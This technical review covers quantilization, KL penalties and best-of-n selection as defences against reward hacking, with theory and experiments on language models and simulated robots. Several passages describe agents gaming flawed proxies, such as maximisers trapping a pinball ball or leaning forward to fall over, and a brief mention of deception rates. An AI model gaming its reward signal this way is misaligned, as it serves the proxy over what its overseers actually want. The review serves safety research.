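Researchers often describe how far best-of-n moves from the base by its KL divergence, using the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 3.6 nats at n = 100. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves that this formula is an upper bound under fairly general conditions. The true value can be much lower, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives an example in which it never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n becomes. Two agents with the same KL divergence can also carry very different risks, because best-of-100 makes no answer more than 100 times as likely as it is under the base, while a trained model at 3.6 nats has no such limit.

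### Why a KL penalty is not quantilization

Quantilization limits how much more likely any single action can become than it is under the base distribution, whereas a KL penalty constrains only the average log density ratio. People sometimes treat the two as equivalent because both keep an agent near the base. If no action is more than 1/q times as likely as under the base, the average log ratio can't exceed log(1/q). The converse fails, because the average can be small even when one of the ratios is enormous.

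Suppose the base takes some action once in a billion decisions. An agent takes it 1% of the time and otherwise copies the base. Its KL divergence is

0.01 × log(0.01/10⁻⁹) + 0.99 × log 0.99 ≈ 0.15 nats

The action has become ten million times as likely. A quantilizer would need a q of one in ten million to take it that often. A quantilizer with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats has q = 0.86, and makes no action more than 1.16 times as likely. If this one action accounted for all of the base's hidden loss, and k were 0.01, that quantilizer's expected loss would be at most 0.012, while the expected loss of the agent with the same KL divergence would be 100,000.

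Making the action rarer in the base distribution hardly helps. If its base probability were one in a billion billion, a budget of 0.15 nats would still let the agent take it about 0.43% of the time. Under a quantilizer, the limit would fall in proportion to the base probability, by a factor of a billion.

A KL limit protects better against gibberish than against dangerous plans in ordinary prose. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, searched for strings that a reward model would score highly. Their best string had a log probability of about −1,340 under the base model, Llama 2 chat. An agent that returned it 1% of the time would use more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raise its average score by less than 0.03. A dangerous plan in ordinary prose is far more probable than that string, so returning it would use much less KL.

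Developers usually apply a penalty of strength β instead of a fixed budget, and the best agent then weights each action by exp(U/β). Suppose β = 1, the one-in-a-billion action scores U, and every other action scores 0. The agent takes that action 1% of the time if U is about 16, half the time if U is just under 21, and 99% of the time if U is just over 25. A modest error in the proxy can therefore make the agent almost certain to take an action that was extremely unlikely under the base distribution.

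The two methods become much more similar if designers first replace each score with its percentile in the base, so that scores run evenly from 0 to 1. No action can then outscore the rest by a wide margin. For small β, the optimal agent makes no action more than about 1/β times as likely as it is in the base, so β = 0.01 gives roughly the same cap as best-of-100. Khalaf and colleagues show that best-of-Poisson closely matches this agent. When the two have the same average score, their KL divergences from the base differ by at most 0.007 nats. However, the cap applies to the optimal agent, which training may not reach.

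Designers who can compute both models' probabilities have a more direct remedy. Before releasing an answer, they can check its density ratio and, if the ratio exceeds 1/q, replace the answer with a fresh draw from the base. The resulting agent is at most 1/q + 1 times as likely as the base to give any particular answer, regardless of how the model was trained.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa and colleagues write the proxy as true utility plus an error, which is the hidden loss c. They prove that a KL limit can fail completely when this error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error larger than x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x.

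Their theorem states that if proxy scores are heavy-tailed under the base, some agent has an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base. To construct this agent, they pick a high score t and raise the total probability of all actions scoring above t to c₀/t, where c₀ is a constant. Together, these actions contribute at least c₀ to the average score. The KL divergence is about c₀/t times the log of the factor by which their probability increased. With a heavy tail, that log grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence approaches zero as t rises.

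For example, suppose the share of base actions that score above x is 1/x³ for x ≥ 1, and take c₀ = 10.

| t | Base probability of scoring above t | Agent's probability | Gain in average score | KL divergence | Density ratio above t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | about 15 | 0.15 nats | 10 million |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a billion billion | 1 in 100,000 | about 15 | 0.0003 nats | 10 trillion |

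An agent that stays this close to the base can gain almost no true utility if true utility has light tails. Kwa and colleagues call this result "catastrophic Goodhart", in which the score rises without limit but true utility ends up no higher than the base's. The agent loses its usefulness but doesn't necessarily cause a disaster. However, the same construction applies to any heavy-tailed quantity. If the hidden losses have a tail of 1/x³, some agent with a KL divergence near zero has an arbitrarily large expected loss. The base's average loss would be 1.5 in that case, so a 0.1-quantilizer would lose at most 15 on average, and only 3.2 even if the proxy ranked actions exactly by their hidden loss.

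The theorem shows that such agents exist, but Kwa and colleagues don't claim that training will find them. They think it more likely that training under a fixed penalty would increase both an agent's score and its KL divergence. They also found that the scores from two open reward models looked light-tailed. They suggest bounding the proxy as a precaution, though this has a drawback where real outcomes are heavy-tailed. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards would receive the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one if both were past the cap.

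If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility, and true utility has no upper limit, the best agent's average true utility instead rises without limit as the KL penalty weakens. When true utility and error both have light tails, a very high score usually comes from a combination of the two. If both are normally distributed with equal variance, true utility makes up half of any gain in score on average. When the error has the heavier tail, a very high score usually comes from one huge error, and the action's true utility is no better than average.

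Kwa and colleagues also study an agent that picks at random among all actions scoring above a threshold. This agent is a quantilizer, with q equal to the base probability of reaching the threshold. If the independent errors have sufficiently heavy tails, its average true utility returns to the base distribution's as q approaches zero, so a strict quantilizer can lose its entire advantage over sampling from the base. If the errors have very light tails, its average true utility grows without limit as q approaches zero.

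The favourable results depend heavily on the proxy's error being independent of true utility. In one counterexample, true utility V follows a standard normal distribution. The proxy equals V when V is below −1 or above 1, and otherwise has a normal error with standard deviation 2. The error averages zero at every V and has a light tail. Even so, almost all of the very highest scores belong to mediocre actions, because only those have errors. Average true utility among the top scorers therefore approaches a fixed value instead of growing without limit. Kwa and colleagues give that value as zero, but it is 1, because actions with V just below 1 reach a very high score with the smallest errors.

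*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) reaches a related conclusion by studying the correlation between proxy and goal within the top fraction of options, the set a quantilizer samples from. When both the goal and the error are normal, the correlation falls to zero extremely slowly as the fraction shrinks. When the goal is bounded and the error is exponential, the correlation disappears once the fraction is small enough, so further selection is useless. If the error instead follows a power law, the correlation becomes negative, and further selection does harm.

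For errors of that last kind, they suggest a rough limit on selection. With an overall correlation of 0.9 between proxy and goal, selecting a smaller fraction than the top 49% can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99 the limit is 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. Past these limits, stricter selection can lower the average goal value, but not necessarily below the base distribution's average. If errors are independent of the goal, a better action always has at least as good a chance of passing the cut-off, so the average among those that pass can't be lower than the base's.

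Worse outcomes require errors that depend on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but its tail is thickest where the goal is most negative. As the selected fraction shrinks, the average goal value of the selected options falls without limit. The quantilizer's cap still holds at any fixed q. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, the base's gross hidden loss averages at most 0.05, so a 0.01-quantilizer loses at most 100 times that, or 5, on average.

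### Between KL and the highest ratio

Rényi divergence is a family of measures that includes both KL divergence and the quantity a quantilizer limits. The divergence of order α is

1/(α − 1) × log of the agent's average of (density ratio)^(α−1)

The Rényi divergence of order α becomes the KL divergence as α approaches 1. At α = 2 it is the log of the average density ratio, and as α goes to infinity it becomes the log of the highest ratio. Quantilization caps this highest ratio, so it is the limiting case of the family.

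All measures in the table have the same budget of log 100, or 4.6 nats, which is what a 0.01-quantilizer uses. Proxy scores are normally distributed, and the fourth column is for the action discussed earlier, which has a base probability of one in a billion.

| Order | Best-scoring rule | Average proxy score | Largest chance of the rare action | What designers must know about hidden loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
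| 1 (KL) | Weight by exp(U/β) | 3.03 | 1 in 4 | Its spread, and that its tail is light |
| 2 | Weight by how far U exceeds a cut-off | 2.75 | 1 in 3,200 | Its average square |
| Infinite | Quantilizer | 2.67 | 1 in 10 million | Its average |

Moving from the quantilizer to the KL limit gains 0.36 standard deviations of proxy score and makes the worst case 2.5 million times as likely. The KL entry in the last column follows from a result in Mroueh's paper. If a quantity has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, an agent can raise its average by at most σ√(2 × KL). This bound is useful for hidden loss only if designers have reason to believe that the losses have such tails.

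Order 2 corresponds to a chi-squared penalty, since the chi-squared divergence is the average density ratio minus one. It rests on the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

agent's average |c| ≤ √(average density ratio × base's average c²)

For a quantilizer, the average ratio is at most 1/q. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, a 0.01-quantilizer therefore loses at most 0.1 × √100 = 1, compared with at most 5 under the ordinary cap. But the average squared error is harder to establish than the average error, because it depends more on rare, large errors. A loss of a million with a probability of one in a billion adds 0.001 to the average loss and 1,000 to the average squared loss.

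Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from r, the correlation between proxy and true utility under the base. They measure both in standard deviations above the base's average and prove that

gain in true utility ≥ (1/r) × (gain in proxy score − √((1 − r²) × chi-squared divergence))

The bound comes from splitting the proxy into a part proportional to true utility and an unrelated remainder. The square root is the most that the remainder can contribute to the agent's score. If r is 0.9, a 0.1-quantilizer over normal scores gains 1.75 on the proxy and has a chi-squared divergence of 9, so its true utility rises by at least 0.5. At q = 0.01 the bound is negative, so it doesn't guarantee any improvement. Like k, r is hard to estimate because a sample of judged actions may contain none of the rare disasters.

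Designers can also use the bound to set the strength of the penalty. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this framework, gives the strength as √(1 − r²) standard deviations of the proxy per unit of the square root of the divergence. This is 0.44 at r = 0.9 and 0.87 at r = 0.5.

For agents that act over many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues compare how often the agent and the base visit each state, as Kosoy's quantilal policies do. Comparing only the choices made in each state isn't enough. An agent that controls an insulin pump might give slightly less insulin than the base at every step and leave the patient's glucose almost always far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on the choices alone can guarantee an improvement in true utility.

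Huang and colleagues apply the chi-squared idea when sampling, without further training. Their method gives zero weight to any answer whose score U is below a cut-off λ, and multiplies the base probability of every other answer by (U − λ)/β. It estimates λ from a batch of answers, choosing the value that makes the weights average one. It then draws new answers and accepts each with probability proportional to its weight. If scores run from 0 to R, the ideal version makes no answer more than 1 + R/β times as likely as the base does. With R = 1 and β = 0.01, that limit is 101, whereas a KL penalty of the same strength allows ratios of up to e¹⁰⁰. The method needs about R/β draws, up to logarithmic factors. Huang and colleagues prove that with this many draws, the error in λ weakens the guarantee by only a constant factor.

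The method is called pessimistic because it limits how often it picks rare answers, where the proxy is least reliable. Its guarantee depends on ε, the square root of the proxy's average squared error under the base. In best-of-n, drawing more answers raises the chance of including a good one, but the possible loss from proxy errors grows as ε√n. Even with the best choice of n, the shortfall can be of order ε^(2/3), or about 0.01 when ε is 0.001. The pessimistic method reduces this to order ε, and drawing more answers never makes it perform worse than its guarantee. To get the best guarantee, though, designers have to set β using ε and the rarity of good answers, and they may know neither.

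No method can do much better with this information. If a fraction s of the base's answers are good, Huang and colleagues' lower bound implies a worst-case shortfall of at least about ε/(4√s). A quantilizer with q = s comes within a constant factor of this bound. Its hidden loss averages at most ε/√s, and so does the proxy's error on the good answers. The quantilizer's proxy score is at least as high as that of an agent that picks only good answers, so its true utility is at most 2ε/√s below that agent's. The pessimistic method has the advantage when the best comparison agent makes a few excellent answers much more likely and leaves the rest close to their base rates.

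Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, object that this approach is too conservative because it holds back from every unusual answer, including those the proxy scores correctly. They apply the pessimism to each answer separately. A small network learns to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, so a large prediction error on a new answer suggests that the answer is unfamiliar. The agent subtracts a multiple of this error from the proxy score and returns the best of n answers by the adjusted score. Their proof that this beats ordinary best-of-n covers only a simplified linear setting, and the method depends on the network's error being largest where the proxy's is. Even if that condition fails, the agent still chooses among n draws from the base distribution, so no answer becomes more than n times as likely as it was under that distribution.

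## What experiments show about selection from a base

The cap limits how much hidden loss selection can add, but it doesn't predict how well the selected actions will turn out. Researchers have measured how well they do in simple simulated tasks, language models and simulated robots.

### Quantilizers trained on human play

Carey built quantilizers for three simulated tasks from recordings of people playing them. For each task, Carey ranked the recorded episodes by a proxy, kept the top fraction q and trained a neural network to predict the players' actions in those episodes. One comparison agent imitated all the recordings, and another used reinforcement learning to maximise the proxy.

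| Task | Recorded episodes | Proxy | True measure | What the maximiser did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car: a car between two hills | 901 | Rightward position at each time step | One point lost per time step | Stayed on the right-hand hill instead of finishing |
| Hopper: a one-legged robot | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Distance travelled plus length of the episode | Leaned forward and fell over |
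| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Score minus a penalty for time the ball spends between two bumpers | Trapped the ball between the bumpers |

The maximisers earned high proxy scores but low true reward, and the quantilizers beat them on all three tasks. The quantilizers clearly beat the imitator only in Hopper at q = 0.01. With milder selection in Hopper they were not substantially better than the imitator, and in Mountain Car and Video Pinball they did somewhat worse. Carey claims in the abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks, but it consistently outperformed only the maximisers. The results appear only in a chart, for q = 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01 with five training runs each, so exact scores are not available.

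The Video Pinball result is the most surprising, because Video Pinball is the only one of the three tasks where true utility can never exceed the proxy and the guarantee therefore applies. But the guarantee only sets a lower bound on true utility, and a quantilizer can meet that bound and still do worse than imitation. Carey also gives no estimate of k for the players, so nobody can calculate the bound.

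The most likely cause is poor imitation. At q = 0.01 the network had about 38 episodes to learn from in Hopper, nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball, where it also had to learn from screen images. If it had copied the selected pinball players accurately, stricter selection should have raised the game score, but Carey found no clear trend. In Mountain Car the proxy score did rise as q fell, so selection worked there. But it may have favoured the wrong episodes, since a player who lingers on the right-hand hill collects more of the proxy than one who drives straight to the finish.

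The trained networks also weren't exact quantilizers. Carey selected whole episodes, but the network learned individual actions, so it could combine moves from different players into an episode that nobody had played. In Hopper, the network predicted a push of −1, 0 or 1 at each joint, and the agent applied the average prediction. If half the players pushed a joint forwards and half pushed it backwards, the agent would hold it still, which none of them did. The 1/q cap doesn't cover an action that has zero probability under the base.

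### When more selection lowers true reward

Experiments with language models avoid the problem of imperfect imitation, because the model that generates the candidate answers is the base. Most of these experiments use best-of-n.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton set the pattern for this work in 2022. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a fixed "gold" reward model takes the place of human judgement and supplies the preference labels for training the proxies. As n grew, the average gold score of the selected answers first rose and then fell, while the proxy score continued to rise. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base, the change in gold score follows the curve

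αd − βd²

which peaks at d = α/(2β). With the base held at 1.2 billion parameters and the training data at 90,000 examples, α and β changed smoothly with the size of the proxy. The researchers could therefore predict the peak gold score for proxies of different sizes.

A larger training set also raises the peak, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports experiments with proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and with 8,192 sampled answers to each prompt. It fits the highest average gain in gold reward as a linear function of √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. The 500-fold increase in M over that range raises √(log M) by only 40%.

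Khalaf and colleagues call the eventual fall in true reward inevitable for a broad class of methods, but their theorem, even apart from its error about turning points, allows true reward to keep rising. A simpler condition guarantees a fall. As n grows, best-of-n settles on the highest-scoring answers, and if those are worth less than the average answer it returned at some smaller n, true reward has to drop.

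Their remedy, HedgeTune, chooses n from a sample of answers that have both a proxy score and a true score. It converts each proxy score into a percentile u and looks for the value of n at which

average of (true reward × (1 + n log u) × uⁿ⁻¹) = 0

where the average is over the base. The expression is the rate at which average true reward changes with n. The factor 1 + n log u is positive only for answers above the percentile e^(−1/n), which is about the 98th at n = 50. A small increase in n shifts probability to those answers from all the others, and HedgeTune stops where the gain and the loss balance. If true reward turns more than once, the balance point may be a trough or a lesser peak.

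Khalaf and colleagues first tested soft best-of-n on a proxy reward with a flaw they had built in. They generated 60,000 answers to one summarization prompt with Pythia-1.4B, a small open model. The true reward equalled the proxy except among the top-scoring answers, where it fell as the proxy rose. When the flaw covered the top 5% of answers, soft best-of-n at its best setting achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from about n = 50 onwards. At n = 50, ordinary best-of-n chose an answer from that top 5% in 92% of cases.

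A more realistic test used 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences, supplied the true scores, and much smaller models trained on its preferences served as proxies. In some runs, a quarter of the proxies' training labels were wrong. Tuning found the peak in cases where true reward rose and then fell as selection grew stronger. When the proxy conflicted with true reward throughout, the best choice was not to select at all.

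HedgeTune therefore works when designers can score a good sample of answers by what they really want. Khalaf and colleagues suggest using a stronger reward model, which takes more compute, for this one-time calibration. If the stronger model misses the same flaws as the proxy, the tuned n will be too high.

The pessimistic method of Yu and colleagues lowers an answer's score according to how unfamiliar the answer looks, so it needs no true scores. They tested it on school word problems (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH-500) and other kinds of reasoning (BigBench-Hard), all with answers that are either right or wrong. The base was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the main proxy was the open reward model OASST, and n ranged from 1 to 512. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

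| Benchmark | Proxy alone, best n | Proxy alone, n = 512 | Familiarity alone, n = 512 | Both, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 80.3 | 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 11.9 | 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 22.1 | 11.0 |

Ordinary best-of-n lost accuracy on all three benchmarks, and on BigBench-Hard it eventually chose a wrong answer almost every time. The pessimistic method prevented most of the loss on GSM8K, though its accuracy fell 1.5 points from its peak. The paper's headline gain of 15.5% over the proxy compares the pessimistic method at its best n with the proxy at n = 512. With both at n = 512, the gain is about 13%.

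On the two harder benchmarks, ignoring the proxy and choosing the most familiar answer worked better than combining familiarity with the proxy. Yu and colleagues had trained their measure of familiarity only on GSM8K problems, so this is some evidence that it carries over to other tasks. But part of the benefit may come from formatting. In one of their examples, the answer that the proxy scored highest out of 1,000 was long, wrong and lacked the required marker before the final number. The answer chosen by the pessimistic method, for a different question, was short and correct and had the marker. If familiarity partly reflects formatting, it would be a weaker safeguard against a dangerous plan written in an ordinary style.

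### Robots that choose among sampled actions

A robot can use best-of-N by sampling several movements, predicting the result of each and carrying out the one with the highest score. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in simulation in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*. Their base was π0.5, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The proxy gave equal weight to safety and task progress, both predicted by a physics simulator to which they had added errors. The true measure was how often the robot completed its task without breaking a safety rule, such as a rule against touching a simulated human hand.

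The experiment covered 60 cases, each run ten times. Without selection, the robot completed 43.8% of episodes safely and broke a rule in 10.3%. With 75 candidates and an accurate simulator, safe completions rose to 49.8% and rule-breaking fell to 4.5%. With the faulty simulators, the figures averaged 47.0% and 9.1%, so selection still helped on average, but most of the reduction in rule-breaking was lost.

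Too much selection did harm in some groups of tasks. When the simulated arm responded too strongly to commands, safe completion on the hardest tasks near human hands fell from 82% at N = 30 to 70% at N = 75, and the share of episodes with a violation rose from 10% to 18%. Khattar and colleagues chose these tasks after seeing the results, which exaggerates such effects. But when they increased the number of runs per case from 10 to 18, safe completion still fell, from 77% to 64%.

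The next table compares soft best-of-N with ordinary best-of-N at N = 75, using one of the better-performing settings for each kind of error.

| Error in the simulator | Safe completion, ordinary | Safe completion, soft | Violations, ordinary | Violations, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in object positions | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% |
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
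| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% |

Khattar and colleagues call this a modest mitigation, but even that may overstate the effect, because with 600 episodes per setting, the standard error of a difference in safe completion is nearly 3 points. They also tried four degrees of softness on the same episodes, and none was best on both measures under every error.

Reweighting the proxy was less reliable. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, combine several reward models with calibrated weights and report that this makes language models more robust to reward hacking. Khattar and colleagues used the same idea to rebalance safety and task progress. When the simulated arm responded too weakly, the new weights lowered safe completion from 54.2% to 48.8% and raised violations from 3.2% to 5.1%. When object positions were noisy, the calibration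 gave safety a weight of zero, probably because the noise made predicted violations a poor guide to real ones, and violations rose slightly, from 8.5% to 9.2%. Calibrating a proxy to maximize average reward can therefore remove the part meant to prevent harm.

Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, found that best-of-N can do worse than no selection when the proxy has little training data. Their simulated arm had to open a drawer or slide a plate. The base added random noise to the actions of a policy that imitated demonstrations, and the proxy was a reward model trained on 500 computer-generated preference labels. A single noisy action averaged a return of 755 on the drawer and 878 on the plate. From N = 16, best-of-N did much worse on both tasks, with returns falling to 530 and 375. With 2,000 labels, selection beat a single noisy action at every N.

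They found a larger loss with a planner that draws 256 noisy versions of the imitator's plan, weights them by proxy score and executes the first action of the weighted average. One of them labelled 300 pairs of drawer attempts by hand to train the proxy, and these labels agreed with the true ranking on 97.6% of the pairs the labeller could tell apart. When the planner relied heavily on this proxy, the arm pulled at a point about 10 cm short of the handle, and the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs. The planner's average return was 216, compared with 898 for the imitator, which opened the drawer every time.

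Held-out accuracy, the usual check on a reward model, did not reveal the problem. This proxy predicted 97% of the held-out labels correctly, the highest accuracy of any that Bakshi and Bose trained. Another drawer proxy had a held-out accuracy of 88%, but its scores for the planner's candidate plans had a correlation of only 0.07 with true return. Designers can measure that correlation directly by drawing candidates from the base and having people rank them. Bakshi and Bose used 100 ranked pairs to set how much the planner relied on the proxy. When the rankings came from the true return, the arm succeeded in every run on both tasks and kept 86% to 94% of the imitator's return. This was the safest method they tested, though simply running the imitator worked better on these two tasks.

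Who ranks the pairs also matters. When the person who had labelled the training data also ranked the 100 pairs, the planner relied too heavily on the proxy and opened the drawer in only five of ten runs. With the other researcher's rankings, it barely searched and succeeded in all ten. Labelling the planner's own behaviour helped most. When half of the 500 labels were used this way, the return under strong selection rose from 504 to 834.

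### Measured failures and the cap

None of these studies compares a measured loss with the 1/q or n cap. El and Zou's deception rates can be compared with a factor of two, but they come from models retrained on selected outputs, so they also include any deception the training added.

Most of the failures in these experiments are too common for the cap to limit them. On GSM8K, the base answers at least 20.7% of problems wrongly, since even the best n gave only 79.3% correct answers. The cap is n times the base's failure rate, so it exceeds 100% from n = 5 onwards, and no result at n = 512 could come near it. In the robot experiments, 10.3% of episodes had a violation without selection. Even if the robot selected only once per episode, the cap would pass 100% at N = 10. It could select up to 40 times, and the factors of N from each selection can multiply.

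The cap is informative for failures that are rare under the base, but such failures barely affect an average. Suppose one answer in 100,000 is catastrophic and always gets the highest score. Best-of-50 would return such an answer about once in 2,000 selections, close to the 50-fold increase that the cap allows. If every other answer were correct, average accuracy would fall by 0.05 percentage points. A trial of 600 selected answers would have a 26% chance of containing at least one catastrophe, and most of Bakshi and Bose's settings had ten runs.

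So we can conclude little about catastrophic risk from the evidence that moderate selection improves average quality and that stronger selection can reverse the gain. Accuracy fell on BigBench-Hard, but that does not show that the cap failed. Rare losses could still have been large where a tuned n gave good average results.

Bakshi and Bose tested a different guarantee, which limits the loss from selection according to the spread of the proxy's errors and the chi-squared divergence from the base. At 2,042 states of their simulated tasks, they compared the expected true return after selection with the average true return of all the candidate plans. When they gave the planner the true spread of errors, selection never lowered the expected return. Their theorem implies this result, so the test mainly confirms that they applied the rule correctly. A more informative test used a spread estimated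 from 100 ranked pairs. In twelve of thirteen settings, the worst loss at any state was at most 0.22 standard deviations of true return, whereas unrestricted selection's worst loss was between 1.6 and 8.0. These losses were in ordinary task performance, such as leaving a drawer shut.

A similar test of the n cap would need many more samples. In the example with one catastrophe per 100,000 answers, a million draws from the base would contain about ten catastrophes. Researchers could count these to estimate the base rate, then divide the same draws into 20,000 groups of 50 and count how often best-of-50 picks a catastrophe. The cap follows from arithmetic, so a rate clearly above it would point to a fault in the sampling or the counting. The test would be useful for measuring how close real proxies come to the cap, which depends on whether they rank dangerous answers near the top.

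Khattar and colleagues' data give a partial answer for robots. At decisions saved from their runs with noisy object positions, they discarded every candidate action that the simulator predicted to be unsafe and chose the best of the rest by task progress. The chosen action was in fact unsafe at 95 decisions with five candidates and at 161 with 75, a 1.7-fold increase, while the cap rose 15-fold. Some of the increase may come from 268 decisions that the five-candidate count leaves out because none of the five looked safe. The published counts start at five candidates, so they don't give the unsafe rate for a single unselected action, which the cap multiplies. The researchers could calculate that rate from their existing data, because they checked all 75 candidates at each of these decisions in the accurate simulator.
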